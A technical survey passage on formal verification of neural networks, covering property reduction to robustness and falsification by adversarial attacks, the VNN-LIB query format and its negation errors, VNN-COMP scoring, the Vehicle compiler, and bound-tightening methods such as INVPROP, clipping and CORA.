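The equivalence theorem states that the original network satisfies its property if and only if every reduced network satisfies its own. The proof follows a violation through the construction:

1. An input violates the original property exactly when it satisfies the negation, and so exactly when it satisfies at least one disjunct.
2. It satisfies a disjunct exactly when every row of A·y ≤ b holds, because each row is one of the disjunct's inequalities in rearranged form.
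3. If every row holds, every neuron in the suffix's first layer outputs zero. Output 0 is then zero, which is not greater than output 1, so the reduced property fails.
4. If some row does not hold, its neuron is positive. No neuron can be negative and cancel it out, so output 0 is positive and this input does not violate the reduced property.

An input therefore violates the original property exactly when it violates at least one reduced property, so the verdicts on the reduced problems combine in the same way as those of targeted queries. The theorem relies on there being a largest number below any constant, which is true of floating-point numbers but not of real numbers.

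### Running attacks on the reduced problems

Adversarial attacks look for violations of robustness, so the same reduction lets them search for violations of other properties. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) tested this with a tool called DNNF. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* lists DNNF as an entrant that can only refute properties.

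DNNF adds two parts to the construction. The first is a layer in front of the network that converts numbers between 0 and 1 into the actual input range, so that every attack can search the same kind of region. For the region |x| ≤ 1 in the running example, this layer would compute x = 2z − 1, with z between 0 and 1. The second is a connection that carries the original inputs to the end of the network, where the suffix can compare them with the outputs to check properties such as "the output must exceed the input".

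An attack can also use the suffix by minimizing output 0, which is the total amount by which the inequalities of a disjunct fail. Inequalities that already hold add nothing to this total, and lowering it moves the attack towards a violation.

Shriver and colleagues first examined 17 existing benchmarks and found that the method covers every property in 16 of them. The remaining benchmark concerns the behavior of an adaptive cruise control system over time. DNNF itself accepts only input regions defined by a separate range for each input, and it fully supports 13 of the 17 benchmarks.

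They then compared five attacks and TensorFuzz, a program that tries randomly altered inputs, with four verifiers, limiting each run to one hour. The attacks included PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which also takes repeated small steps but has no random starting point. For each type of tool, the table shows on how many problems at least one tool of that type found a violation.

| Networks and property | Problems | Verifiers | Attacks and TensorFuzz |
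|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE (steering a car): output stays within limits | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| MNIST: scores of two digits stay closer to each other than to a third | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet: steering limit for a given range of collision probability | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The MNIST property shows how far linear inequalities reach beyond rankings. It requires scores a and b to be closer to each other than either is to c, so one way to violate it is for a to be at least as close to c as to b. This can happen in two ways:

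- c ≥ b and 2a ≥ b + c
- b ≥ c and b + c ≥ 2a

Exchanging a and b gives two more, so the unsafe set is a union of four polytopes with two faces each.

The verifiers did well on the small ACAS Xu networks, and Neurify was often faster than the attacks. The attacks and TensorFuzz still found three violations that the verifiers missed. TensorFuzz was the best of the six on these networks but found no violations on DAVE. Shriver and colleagues suspect that this is because random changes cover ACAS Xu's five inputs much better than DAVE's 30,000.

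The two DAVE networks show the effect of size. On the one with 10,277 neurons, Neurify found violations of 33 of the 50 properties and timed out on the other 17. On the one with 82,669 neurons, it ran out of memory before finding any. The attacks' median time to find a violation rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. But one attack, DeepFool, found 44 violations on the small network and none on the large one, possibly because it ran with default settings.

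Across all benchmarks and tools of this type, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds. The benchmarks included 291 properties that compare two image classifiers, one with over 588,000 neurons. None of the verifiers could run on these properties. PGD found the most violations, but BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each found at least one that no other tool did, so Shriver and colleagues recommend running several attacks in parallel.

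The comparison counts only violations, which favours the attacks. One of the four verifiers, ERAN, is designed to prove properties and cannot return a violation. The verifiers found no violations for DroNet because they did not support the network's structure. The DroNet and MNIST properties cover every possible image, including random noise, so a violation refutes the property as written but may be an image that a drone's camera would never record.

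## A shared file format that describes violations, 2020 to 2026

Researchers launched the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2020 to compare verifiers on the same problems, and it has run every year since. The verifiers needed a common input format, so since 2021 each problem has come as two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a general format for trained networks, and the other contains the query in VNN-LIB.

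### Why the files describe violations

VNN-LIB 1.0 took its notation from SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers. A file is a list of assertions, and the solver looks for values that make all of them true. Competition files contain inequalities on the inputs and outputs, joined by "and" and "or". They can't express "for every input", but they don't need to, because a single input is enough to show a violation. Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, each file defines a counterexample, so UNSAT proves the property and SAT refutes it.

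*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023), the paper usually cited for version 1.0, defines properties the other way round, as claims that every input in a given set produces an output in a "safe zone". Its example is an adaptive cruise control network that suggests an acceleration y based on the car's speed, the relative speed of another car and the distance between them. The property lists a range for each input and then the safe range −3 ≤ y ≤ 1.

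In a competition file, that last condition has to become "y < −3 or y > 1". If someone copies it unchanged, the solver will search for an acceptable acceleration, and almost any network will appear faulty. Limits are also easy to misstate. The sentence that explains the formula gives the safe range as −1 to 3 instead of −3 to 1.

### The running example as a file

Three lines in the style of VNN-LIB 1.0 express robustness in the running example with ε = 0.6. Names starting with X stand for inputs and those starting with Y for outputs. Numbering starts at zero, so Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2 are the scores of A, B and C. Each operator comes before the values it compares.

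```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

- Line 1 requires x to be at least −0.6.
- Line 2 requires x to be at most 0.6.
- Line 3 requires B or C to score at least as high as A.

Lines 1 and 2 give the input region, unchanged, and line 3 gives the negated output condition. The solver takes the network's equations from the ONNX file, so this file does not contain them. The solver returns UNSAT, so the network is robust. If 0.6 is changed to 1, the solver returns SAT and might give x = 0.8.

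A careless author might instead write down the property itself:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (> Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (> Y_0 Y_2))
```

A solver given this file looks for an input at which A wins. It can return x = 0, so the answer is SAT, and under the competition's convention a robust network counts as faulty. Reading SAT as "the property is satisfied" would be just as wrong, because SAT shows only that A wins somewhere in the region. UNSAT would mean that the network fails on every input in the region, but the competition would record it as a proof of robustness.

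Another mistake is to negate both comparisons correctly but put them on separate lines:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
(assert (>= Y_2 Y_0))
```

All assertions in a file must hold together, so a violation now requires both B and C to reach A's score. No x makes that happen in this network, so the answer is UNSAT for every region, and the file's author gets a false proof that the property holds.

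| Region | Where A wins | Correct file | File that states the property | File with separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0.6 | everywhere | UNSAT | SAT | UNSAT |
| −1 to 1 | in part of the region | SAT | SAT | UNSAT |
| 0.8 to 1 | nowhere | SAT | UNSAT | UNSAT |

Authors can catch both mistakes by evaluating the output constraints at inputs where they already know the network's prediction. The constraints should be false at x = 0, where A wins, but they are true in the file that states the property instead of its negation. They should be true at x = 0.8, where B wins, but they are false in the file with separate lines. Competition organisers can't catch these mistakes, because they check whether an answer is correct for the file and have no record of what its author meant to ask.

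### Points, penalties and the burden of proof

Under the 2025 rules, a tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT, and loses 150 for each wrong one. A timeout, an error or the answer "unknown" scores zero. A tool needs 15 correct answers to make up for one mistake, so a guess raises its expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related problems) receives 100.

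Usually nobody knows the correct answers in advance, so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to prove it by supplying an input. The organisers run the network on that input themselves and ignore any output values that the tool reports. If the input and the resulting output meet the constraints in the file, the tools that answered UNSAT are wrong; otherwise, the SAT answer is wrong.

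Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the points stayed the same in July 2026 but the check became stricter. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that missed the constraints by a small amount. Two opposite answers could therefore both count as correct, because relaxing the constraints can create a violation where the original query has none. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region. If the outputs also meet their constraints exactly, the violation counts against every tool that answered UNSAT. If they miss by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation still receives its 10 points, but the organisers do not penalise the others.

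The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Thirteen tools took part, and the table shows eight of them. The last column also includes SAT answers given without a counterexample.

| Tool | Score | SAT | UNSAT | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
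| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | – | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with branch and bound, solved about 94% of the problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds without splitting into cases. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On these benchmarks, finding violations was much easier than proving that none exist.

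Agate combines all the alternatives in a query into one network instead of building a separate network for each. Its developer, David Shriver, also worked on DNNV. A last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, which contributed to Agate's 955 incorrect results.

The rule is much more lenient towards UNSAT answers, which earn points unless another tool refutes them. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for extreme values. If the range it finds excludes a violation, it answers UNSAT. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound" because the search may have missed a more extreme output. The organisers nevertheless credited 204 of them, and SobolBox had only two incorrect results of any kind. Under this scoring, a good guess that nobody refutes earns the same points as a proof. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs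 for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal.

### What version 1.0 left undefined

Roy and colleagues list four faults of VNN-LIB 1.0:

- It has no formal syntax, so developers wrote solvers that accept incompatible variants of the language.
- It covers only one network with one input and one output. (Each can be a whole array of numbers, such as an image.)
- It has no types, so an author cannot specify whether the solver should calculate with real numbers or with the rounded numbers that computers use.
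- It has no formal semantics, meaning no exact definition of the mathematical problem that a file represents. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver or a translation program handles the files correctly.

Descriptions of version 1.0 of the format differ on what it allows. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things version 1.0 could not express.

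Benchmark authors worked around VNN-LIB's limits by changing their networks. In one benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft, and the network's output must stay close to a linear function of its input. The authors did not see a way to compare inputs with outputs in VNN-LIB, so they added a connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network. Another benchmark tests whether predictions for a power grid obey physical constraints that involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the authors built the trigonometric calculation into the network.

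These additions work like the extra layers of Bunel and colleagues and can be just as correct. But the verifier then checks a different file from the one that runs in the product, and an error in the added part can invalidate the proof. Authors who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into one ONNX file, which also prevented solvers from sharing bounds between identical copies.

### Version 2.0

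Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, along with free programs for reading and checking the files. Roy and colleagues set out its theory in 2026 and formalised the standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A file now consists of a version number, declarations of the networks and a list of assertions. After the version number, the robustness query for the running example looks like this:

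```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(assert (>= X[0] -0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The declarations state that the network has one input and three outputs, and that the solver may treat them as real numbers. A program can use them to catch some mistakes before the search starts. It rejects Y[3], because the outputs are numbered 0 to 2, and it rejects an ONNX file with a different number of outputs. It also rejects a comparison between two constants, such as 0 ≤ 1. But it accepts both the file that states the property and the file with separate lines, because they are well-formed queries.

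The grammar still has no "not", but each of its six comparisons has an opposite, so authors can write any negated condition without it. Negating ≤ gives >, so a solver also has to accept strict inequalities, which Agate could not read at the time of the 2026 competition.

The formal semantics defines a query as a question about existence. Given the networks, the query is satisfiable if

- ∃X: a₁(X) ∧ a₂(X) ∧ … ∧ aₙ(X)

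where X stands for the values of all the inputs and a₁ to aₙ are the assertions. Solvers that follow the standard must therefore agree on what SAT and UNSAT mean. The standard does not define which answer is good news. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network can ever recommend a certain action, and hopes that it can. The file lists the conditions for that action, and SAT is the desired answer. A query file has no field for this information, so the author has to keep track of it elsewhere.

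Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query, which is useful for properties that compare two inputs. Take the claim that C's score never falls as x rises from −1 to 1. A violation consists of two inputs, where the smaller one has the higher score:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
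  (declare-output V real [3]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] U[0]) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[2] V[2]))
```

The query is SAT because C's score falls from 0.75 at −1 to −0.25 at 0. Replacing the last line with (assert (> Y[0] V[0])) tests the same claim for A. That query is UNSAT because A's score is 1 + max(0, x), which never decreases as x increases.

The keyword "equal-to" means that both declarations refer to the same network, so bounds computed for one copy can help with the other. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A specification can also declare and constrain values inside a network.

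All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of the format. In a second track, four of the six benchmarks came only in version 2.0. One of those four tested properties like the claim about C's score on ACAS Xu networks. Most tools could read most of the version 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they didn't support. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

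### Leaving the negation to a compiler

Daggitt (2026) said of verifiers' queries in a talk that "nobody wants to write these by hand". Vehicle and CAISAR generate the queries from a user's statement of what the network should do. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how the Vehicle compiler works.

Suppose that x in the running example is a distance in kilometres, but an engineer prefers to write the property in metres. The engineer uses a variable d and passes 0.001·d to the network:

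- for every d, if −600 ≤ d ≤ 600, then A > B and A > C

The compiler and the solver then proceed as follows:

1. The compiler finds "for every". It replaces this with "there exists", puts a "not" in front of the rest and records that it must reverse the final answer.
2. It moves the "not" inwards. The result is "−600 ≤ d ≤ 600 and (B ≥ A or C ≥ A)".
3. It introduces a variable X for the network's input and notes that X = 0.001·d.
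4. VNN-LIB has names only for values in the network, so d has to go. The compiler solves the equation for d, which gives d = 1000·X, and rewrites the region as −600 ≤ 1000·X ≤ 600.
5. It writes one query with B ≥ A and another with C ≥ A. Both contain the region.
6. The solver answers UNSAT to both, so no violation exists. The compiler's note from step 1 reverses "no violation exists" into "the property is true".

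If the engineer allows distances of up to 1,000 metres either way, the query for B is SAT at X = 0.8. Vehicle then reports that the property is false and gives the counterexample in the engineer's own variable, d = 800. The compiler does not negate "there exists" properties, so for these SAT means the property is true and the returned input is a witness.

According to Vehicle's documentation, the compiler saves a plan alongside the query files for working out from the solver's answers whether the property is true. The plan therefore records whether a SAT answer counts for or against the property, which a VNN-LIB file cannot record. Vehicle also saves a digital fingerprint of each network file, so a later check fails if someone has changed the network since the proof.

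In ACAS Xu, an engineer has to type rescaled values, such as 3.99 instead of 1500. Step 4 avoids this by letting the engineer include the rescaling in the property and write every limit in feet or radians. But the compiler must be able to recover the engineer's variables from the network's inputs. If a property uses two variables, a and b, and passes only their sum to the network, the compiler cannot determine both and stops with an error.

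Each mention of the network in a property initially adds a copy of it to the query. The example mentions the network four times, twice for A and once each for B and C. Extra copies could make the search exponentially slower, so the compiler merges copies whose inputs it can show to be equal.

Daggitt and colleagues compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties in 0.47 seconds and obtained 42 queries. This is exactly the number that the mechanical expansion produces:

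| Properties | Queries for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5, 9 and 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |

The match suggests that the compiler did not produce the shorter form of property 8, which needs only three queries. An appendix to the paper describes a step that merges some alternatives into a single query with an "or", but there is no evidence in the total that this step reduced the number of queries here. The extra queries add solver time but do not change the verdict.

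CAISAR's specifications use WhyML, a language from conventional program verification. Daggitt and colleagues, who develop the competing tool Vehicle, argue that CAISAR and DNNV are less expressive than Vehicle because they allow only a restricted set of input transformations and only one use of one network per property.

A compiler keeps users from forgetting a negation or writing "and" for "or", but they must now trust the compiler. Daggitt and colleagues argue informally that its steps preserve the meaning of a property, and leave a formal proof for future work. The compiler also can't check whether the property is the right one. If an engineer forgets that ACAS Xu chooses the lowest score and writes the wrong requirement, Vehicle will translate it as written.

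### Properties with mixed quantifiers

Vehicle rejects a property if one kind of quantifier lies within the scope of the other. An example from its documentation is that every output value y is reachable:

- for every y, there is an x with f(x) = y

The negated property still contains a "for every x". For each candidate y, the solver would have to prove something about all x, and VNN-LIB cannot express that.

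Counting the kinds of quantifier in the text is not a reliable test. The following property contains only "for every", but the inner "not" turns one of them into "there exists", so it is equivalent to the property above and Vehicle rejects it too:

- for every y, it is not the case that, for every x, f(x) ≠ y

A property can contain both "every" and "some" and still compile if neither is inside the other. For example, "Every x gives an output of at least 0.5, and some x gives an output of at least 0.75" splits into two parts. The compiler negates the "every" part, leaves the "some" part unchanged and combines the two verdicts with "and".

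The word "some" also causes no difficulty when it refers to a finite list, because it can be written out with "or". With three classes A, B and C, "for every x, some class other than A has a negative score" means "for every x, B < 0 or C < 0". The negation is "there is an x with B ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0", which fits in one query.

Some useful properties mix "there is" and "for every" over infinitely many values. For example, "There is an ε above zero such that A wins for every x with |x| ≤ ε" would show that the network tolerates some change around x = 0. Vehicle cannot compile this statement, but the user can choose a value such as ε = 0.6, which leaves only "for every x". If the verifier proves the property for that value, the original statement is also true. If it finds a violation, a smaller ε might still work, so the user has to try again.

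## Sharing work between alternatives and using the unsafe set to prune, 2018 to 2026

Separate queries for each wrong class repeat work, because they share a network and input region. Verifiers can avoid this by bounding all the alternatives together or by reusing results from one query in the next. They can also assume that a violation exists and use that assumption to narrow down where it could be, which often rules out most of the input region.

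### Bounding margins instead of scores

Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden values plus a constant, and so is the margin between two scores. A verifier can treat the margins as one more linear layer and multiply it into the last layer before computing any bounds. If the scores are W·h + b and the matrix M has one row per margin, the margins are (M·W)·h + M·b.

In the running example, the rows of M are (1, −1, 0) for A − B and (1, 0, −1) for A − C. The last two rows of this table are the merged layer:

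| Output | Weight of h1 | Weight of h2 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| A − B | −2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A − C | 0 | −1 | 1.25 |

With ε = 0.6, separate bounds on A and B show only that the margin is at least 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, which does not rule out B reaching A. The merged row gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3, so B cannot reach A.

The difference of 0.6 comes from h1, which raises both scores. If a hidden value has positive weights in both scores, separate bounds are looser by the smaller weight times the width of the hidden value's range, here 1 × 0.6. A hidden value that raises one score and lowers the other adds no looseness. For the whole running example, separate bounds prove robustness only for ε below 0.5, while the merged rows prove it up to the true limit of 0.75.

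In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) say that earlier work customarily folded an output condition into the last layer. The work they review includes Wong and Kolter's convex relaxations and the interval bound propagation of Gowal and others, both bounding methods from 2018. The rows can express any linear inequality on the outputs. For the MNIST property about the distance between scores, one row would compute 2a − b − c.

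### Bounding all the alternatives in one batch

The competition winner α,β-CROWN uses linear bound propagation. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and works backwards through the layers to get a linear function of the input that never exceeds the output of interest. That function's minimum over the input region is a lower bound on the output. All margins can use the same bounds on the hidden neurons, so a graphics processor can compute their linear functions together as one matrix.

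The slides *Clip and Verify*, by the α,β-CROWN Team at UIUC, give the canonical query as whether some x in the input set S satisfies f(x) ≤ 0. Many properties contain several requirements, such as f1(x) ≥ 0 and f2(x) ≥ 0. For these properties, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) compute one linear bound per requirement and process the bounds jointly in *Clip-and-Verify*.

The verifier must rule out every alternative joined by "or". An alternative may consist of several inequalities joined by "and", and the verifier can rule it out by showing that one of them fails throughout the region.

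*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses this shortcut in CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich. Property 3 of ACAS Xu, whose unsafe set is a single polytope, needs only one of four rows, while property 5, which has four half-spaces, needs all four.

An alternative joined by "and" can be impossible even when no single row is enough to prove it. For example, if A must not come last for |x| ≤ 2, a violation needs both B ≥ A and C ≥ A. The merged rows have lower bounds of −2.5 and −0.75, so neither inequality can be ruled out for the whole region. After a split at x = 0, A's margin over C is 1.25 on the right and its margin over B is 1.5 on the left. This rules out C ≥ A on the right and B ≥ A on the left, which proves the property.

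A verifier can drop an alternative class as soon as its bound rules it out, and split the region only for the classes that remain. With ε = 1, the lower bounds are −0.5 for the margin over B and 0.25 for the margin over C, so only B remains. With ε = 1.5, they are −1.5 and −0.25, so both classes remain at first. A split at x = 0 then rules out B on the left and C on the right, so each half has one class left to check, although neither class is ruled out over the whole region.

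### One minimum, or a solver that branches on the class

The single-output form of Bunel and colleagues replaces all the margins with their minimum. This gives the verifier only one output to bound, but the minimum needs an extra ReLU, and relaxing that ReLU can weaken the bound. In the running example, its input is C − B = 0.25 + h2 − 2·h1. With ε = 0.6, interval arithmetic places this between −0.95 and 0.85, so the ReLU is undecided. The resulting lower bounds on the smallest margin are:

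| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Merged rows, then the smaller bound | 0.3 |
| One minimum, ReLU replaced by its upper line | 0.017 |
| One minimum, interval arithmetic | −0.55 |

The property holds with a margin of 0.3, but interval arithmetic on the single output can't prove it and the straight-line relaxation only just does. Splitting on the extra ReLU recovers the lost precision, because each case then involves the margin over one class. A special rule for maxima also avoids the loss here by taking the larger of the upper bounds on B − A and C − A, which are −0.3 and −0.65, and reversing the sign.

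Marabou 2.0 can split on the choice of wrong class as well as on ReLUs. Its default search procedure, DeepSoI, described by Wu and colleagues, adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU and maximum constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. When it has to split, it chooses the constraint with the largest estimated effect on this total. It therefore ranks the choice of class together with the ReLUs, and nobody has to decide the order beforehand.

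Marabou also tightens bounds before the search and simplifies constraints that have only one possible case left. With ε = 1, tight enough bounds let it drop C, as MIPVerify does, which leaves only the targeted query for B. During the search, the solver represents each case split as a change in a variable's bounds instead of adding equations. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the simplex engine's running time.

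NeuralSAT combines a bound-based feasibility check with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for true/false formulas. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records a clause that forbids that combination in the rest of the search. Such a solver could represent "B reaches A" as another true/false choice alongside the ReLU states. The team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* covers the general design but not how NeuralSAT encodes alternative output conditions.

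### Assuming that a violation exists

The methods described so far compute bounds for all inputs in the region and only then use the output condition, to check whether the bounds allow a violation. But a solver searches only for violations, so it can assume the negated output condition from the start.

In the running example with ε = 1, B reaches A only if h1 ≥ 0.75, which means x ≥ 0.75. The search for a win by B therefore only has to cover [0.75, 1], which is one eighth of the region. C reaches A only if h2 ≥ 1.25, but h2 cannot exceed 1, so the query for C is UNSAT.

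Kotha and colleagues express the idea through the smallest value of f, where f(x) ≤ 0 marks a violation. They minimise f over only the inputs in the region that satisfy f(x) ≤ 0, rather than over the whole region. If no such inputs exist, the minimum counts as plus infinity and the property is proved.

Large networks do not reveal the condition x ≥ 0.75 so directly, because a verifier sees each undecided ReLU only through its bounding lines. It may need several rounds, as the query for B shows:

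1. On [−1, 1], h1 = max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. A win for B needs h1 ≥ 0.75, so (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.75 and x ≥ 0.5.
2. On [0.5, 1], x is positive, so the ReLU is active and h1 = x. The same condition now gives x ≥ 0.75.

The smaller region in the second round makes the ReLU exact, which makes the region smaller still. INVPROP, Clip-and-Verify and CORA all make this deduction but carry the information back to the input in different ways.

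### INVPROP

INVPROP, the algorithm of Kotha and colleagues, attaches a multiplier γ to the violation condition. To find the smallest x at which B can win, it minimises

- x + γ·(A − B), with γ ≥ 0

over the whole region. At a violation A − B is zero or negative, so the added term can only lower the value. The minimum is therefore a valid lower bound on x for every violation, whichever γ one chooses. With the line (x + 1)/2 in place of h1, the first round gives:

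| γ | Lower bound on x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |

With γ = 0, the condition has no effect and the method reduces to ordinary bound propagation. INVPROP improves γ by gradient ascent and can stop at any time, because a poor γ loosens the bound without making it false. It needs no linear programming solver and runs on a graphics processor.

The same calculation can tighten the bounds of any hidden neuron. Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with an input x between −2 and 2 and two ReLUs that receive x and x + 1. The output is the sum of the ReLUs and must lie between 1 and 1.02. The input range alone limits the first ReLU's input to [−2, 2], and the output condition alone limits it to 1.02 or less. Together they leave only [0, 0.01], because a negative x gives an output below 1 and a positive x gives 2x + 1, which exceeds 1.02 when x is above 0.01.

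Ordinary bound propagation needs one pass, since the bounds of a layer depend only on earlier layers. With INVPROP, they also depend on later layers, so the algorithm repeats its passes. One test problem was to find all states from which a controller would steer a system into an obstacle ten steps later. Repeating the passes tightened the bounds of one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude. The best earlier method's estimate was 4,021 times as large as the true set, while INVPROP's was 1.46 times as large and took 18 seconds instead of 43.

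The gains for robustness were smaller. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested 50 images on each of four MNIST networks. They compared it with DeepSRGR, an earlier tool that applies the output condition using a linear programming solver. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time in seconds.

| Network | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
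|---|---|---|---|
| FFN4 | 35 (781) | 45 (7.4) | 45 (6.4) |
| FFN5 | 31 (1,689) | 38 (6.7) | 39 (8.7) |
| FFN6 | 31 (6,178) | 29 (5.4) | 30 (1.0) |
| FFN7 | 36 (8,960) | 37 (3.2) | 40 (1.9) |

Adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154. Another test used an object detector with 167,000 neurons. Of the 464 problems in that test, 348 were easy with or without INVPROP. Within five minutes each, α,β-CROWN proved 48 of the other 116 on its own and 54 with INVPROP.

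The object detection test tightened only the last two hidden layers. The computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas the computation for ordinary bound propagation grows linearly.

### Cutting the region with bounds already computed

Zhou and colleagues get the same information from a by-product of bound propagation, a linear function that never exceeds the margin. Wherever this function is positive, the margin is too, so those inputs are proved safe. Verifiers have typically used only the function's minimum over the region. If that was negative, they split the whole region, including the part already proved safe.

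In the running example with ε = 1, the function for A − B is 0.5 − x. Its smallest value is −0.5, so it does not prove that A − B is positive on the whole region. But the function is positive for every x below 0.5, so the verifier can cut the region to [0.5, 1]. On that interval the function becomes 1.5 − 2x, and the next cut leaves [0.75, 1].

With several inputs, the remaining set may have slanted sides. Suppose inputs u and v both range from −1 to 1 and a violation needs u + v ≥ 1.5. Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to use this:

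- Relaxed clipping shrinks the box. Since v is at most 1, u must be at least 0.5, and the same holds for v. The new box has an area of 0.25 instead of 4. A simple formula gives each new limit.
- Complete clipping keeps the inequality and uses it to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. For a neuron that computes u + v, the smaller box gives a lower bound of 1, and the inequality itself gives 1.5.

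Zhou and colleagues wrote a procedure for complete clipping that adjusts one multiplier at a time, although a general linear programming solver could also do the clipping. Their procedure took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

The next table shows the number of subproblems on three competition benchmarks. The first benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers, and the third concerns networks used in computer systems. The last two columns give the total time on verified problems.

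| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Relaxed, seconds | Complete, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 92,402,227 | 5,334,421 | 99 | 84 |
| acasxu | 7,154,387 | 3,124,100 | 1,533,068 | 151 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,691,750 | 2,141,288 | 1,194 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, reducing their number by 96% on lsnc. But on nn4sys it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping, so the extra work on each subproblem outweighed the saving. Neither version increased the number of verified problems by more than one on any of these benchmarks.

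Clipping made more difference on a property about whether a controller can stabilise a small quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 hours with complete clipping. With a larger set of starting states, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and well over a billion subproblems.

### Carrying the unsafe set back through a zonotope

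CORA encloses sets in zonotopes. Every point in a zonotope is the centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. As the set passes through the network, the vectors change and each ReLU approximation adds new factors, but the input's factors remain. The input set and the output enclosure therefore share factors, and Koller and colleagues describe them as two "shadows" of the same higher-dimensional cube. A restriction on the outputs becomes a restriction on the shared factors, which applies directly to the inputs.

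One of their examples has two inputs with factors β1 and β2. After one layer, the first output is 1 + β1/2 − β2/2, and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. A violation must therefore satisfy β1 − β2 ≥ 1. Since both factors lie between −1 and 1, β1 must be at least 0 and β2 at most 0. This leaves a quarter of the original input square.

When approximation errors contribute to an output, the method gives their factors whichever values make a violation easiest. In the running example with ε = 1, CORA's approximation of the ReLU is

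- h1 = 0.25 + 0.5·x + 0.25·β, with β between −1 and 1

The margin over B is then 1 − x − 0.5·β. Setting β = 1 minimizes it, so a violation requires x ≥ 0.5, as in the first round of the other methods. Koller and colleagues prove in general that this step never discards an unsafe input.

Computing exact limits for the restricted factors would require two linear programs per dimension, so CORA estimates them with a formula. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, using exact limits reduced the average number of subproblems only from 277.6 to 277.0 but increased the average time from 1 second to 823 seconds.

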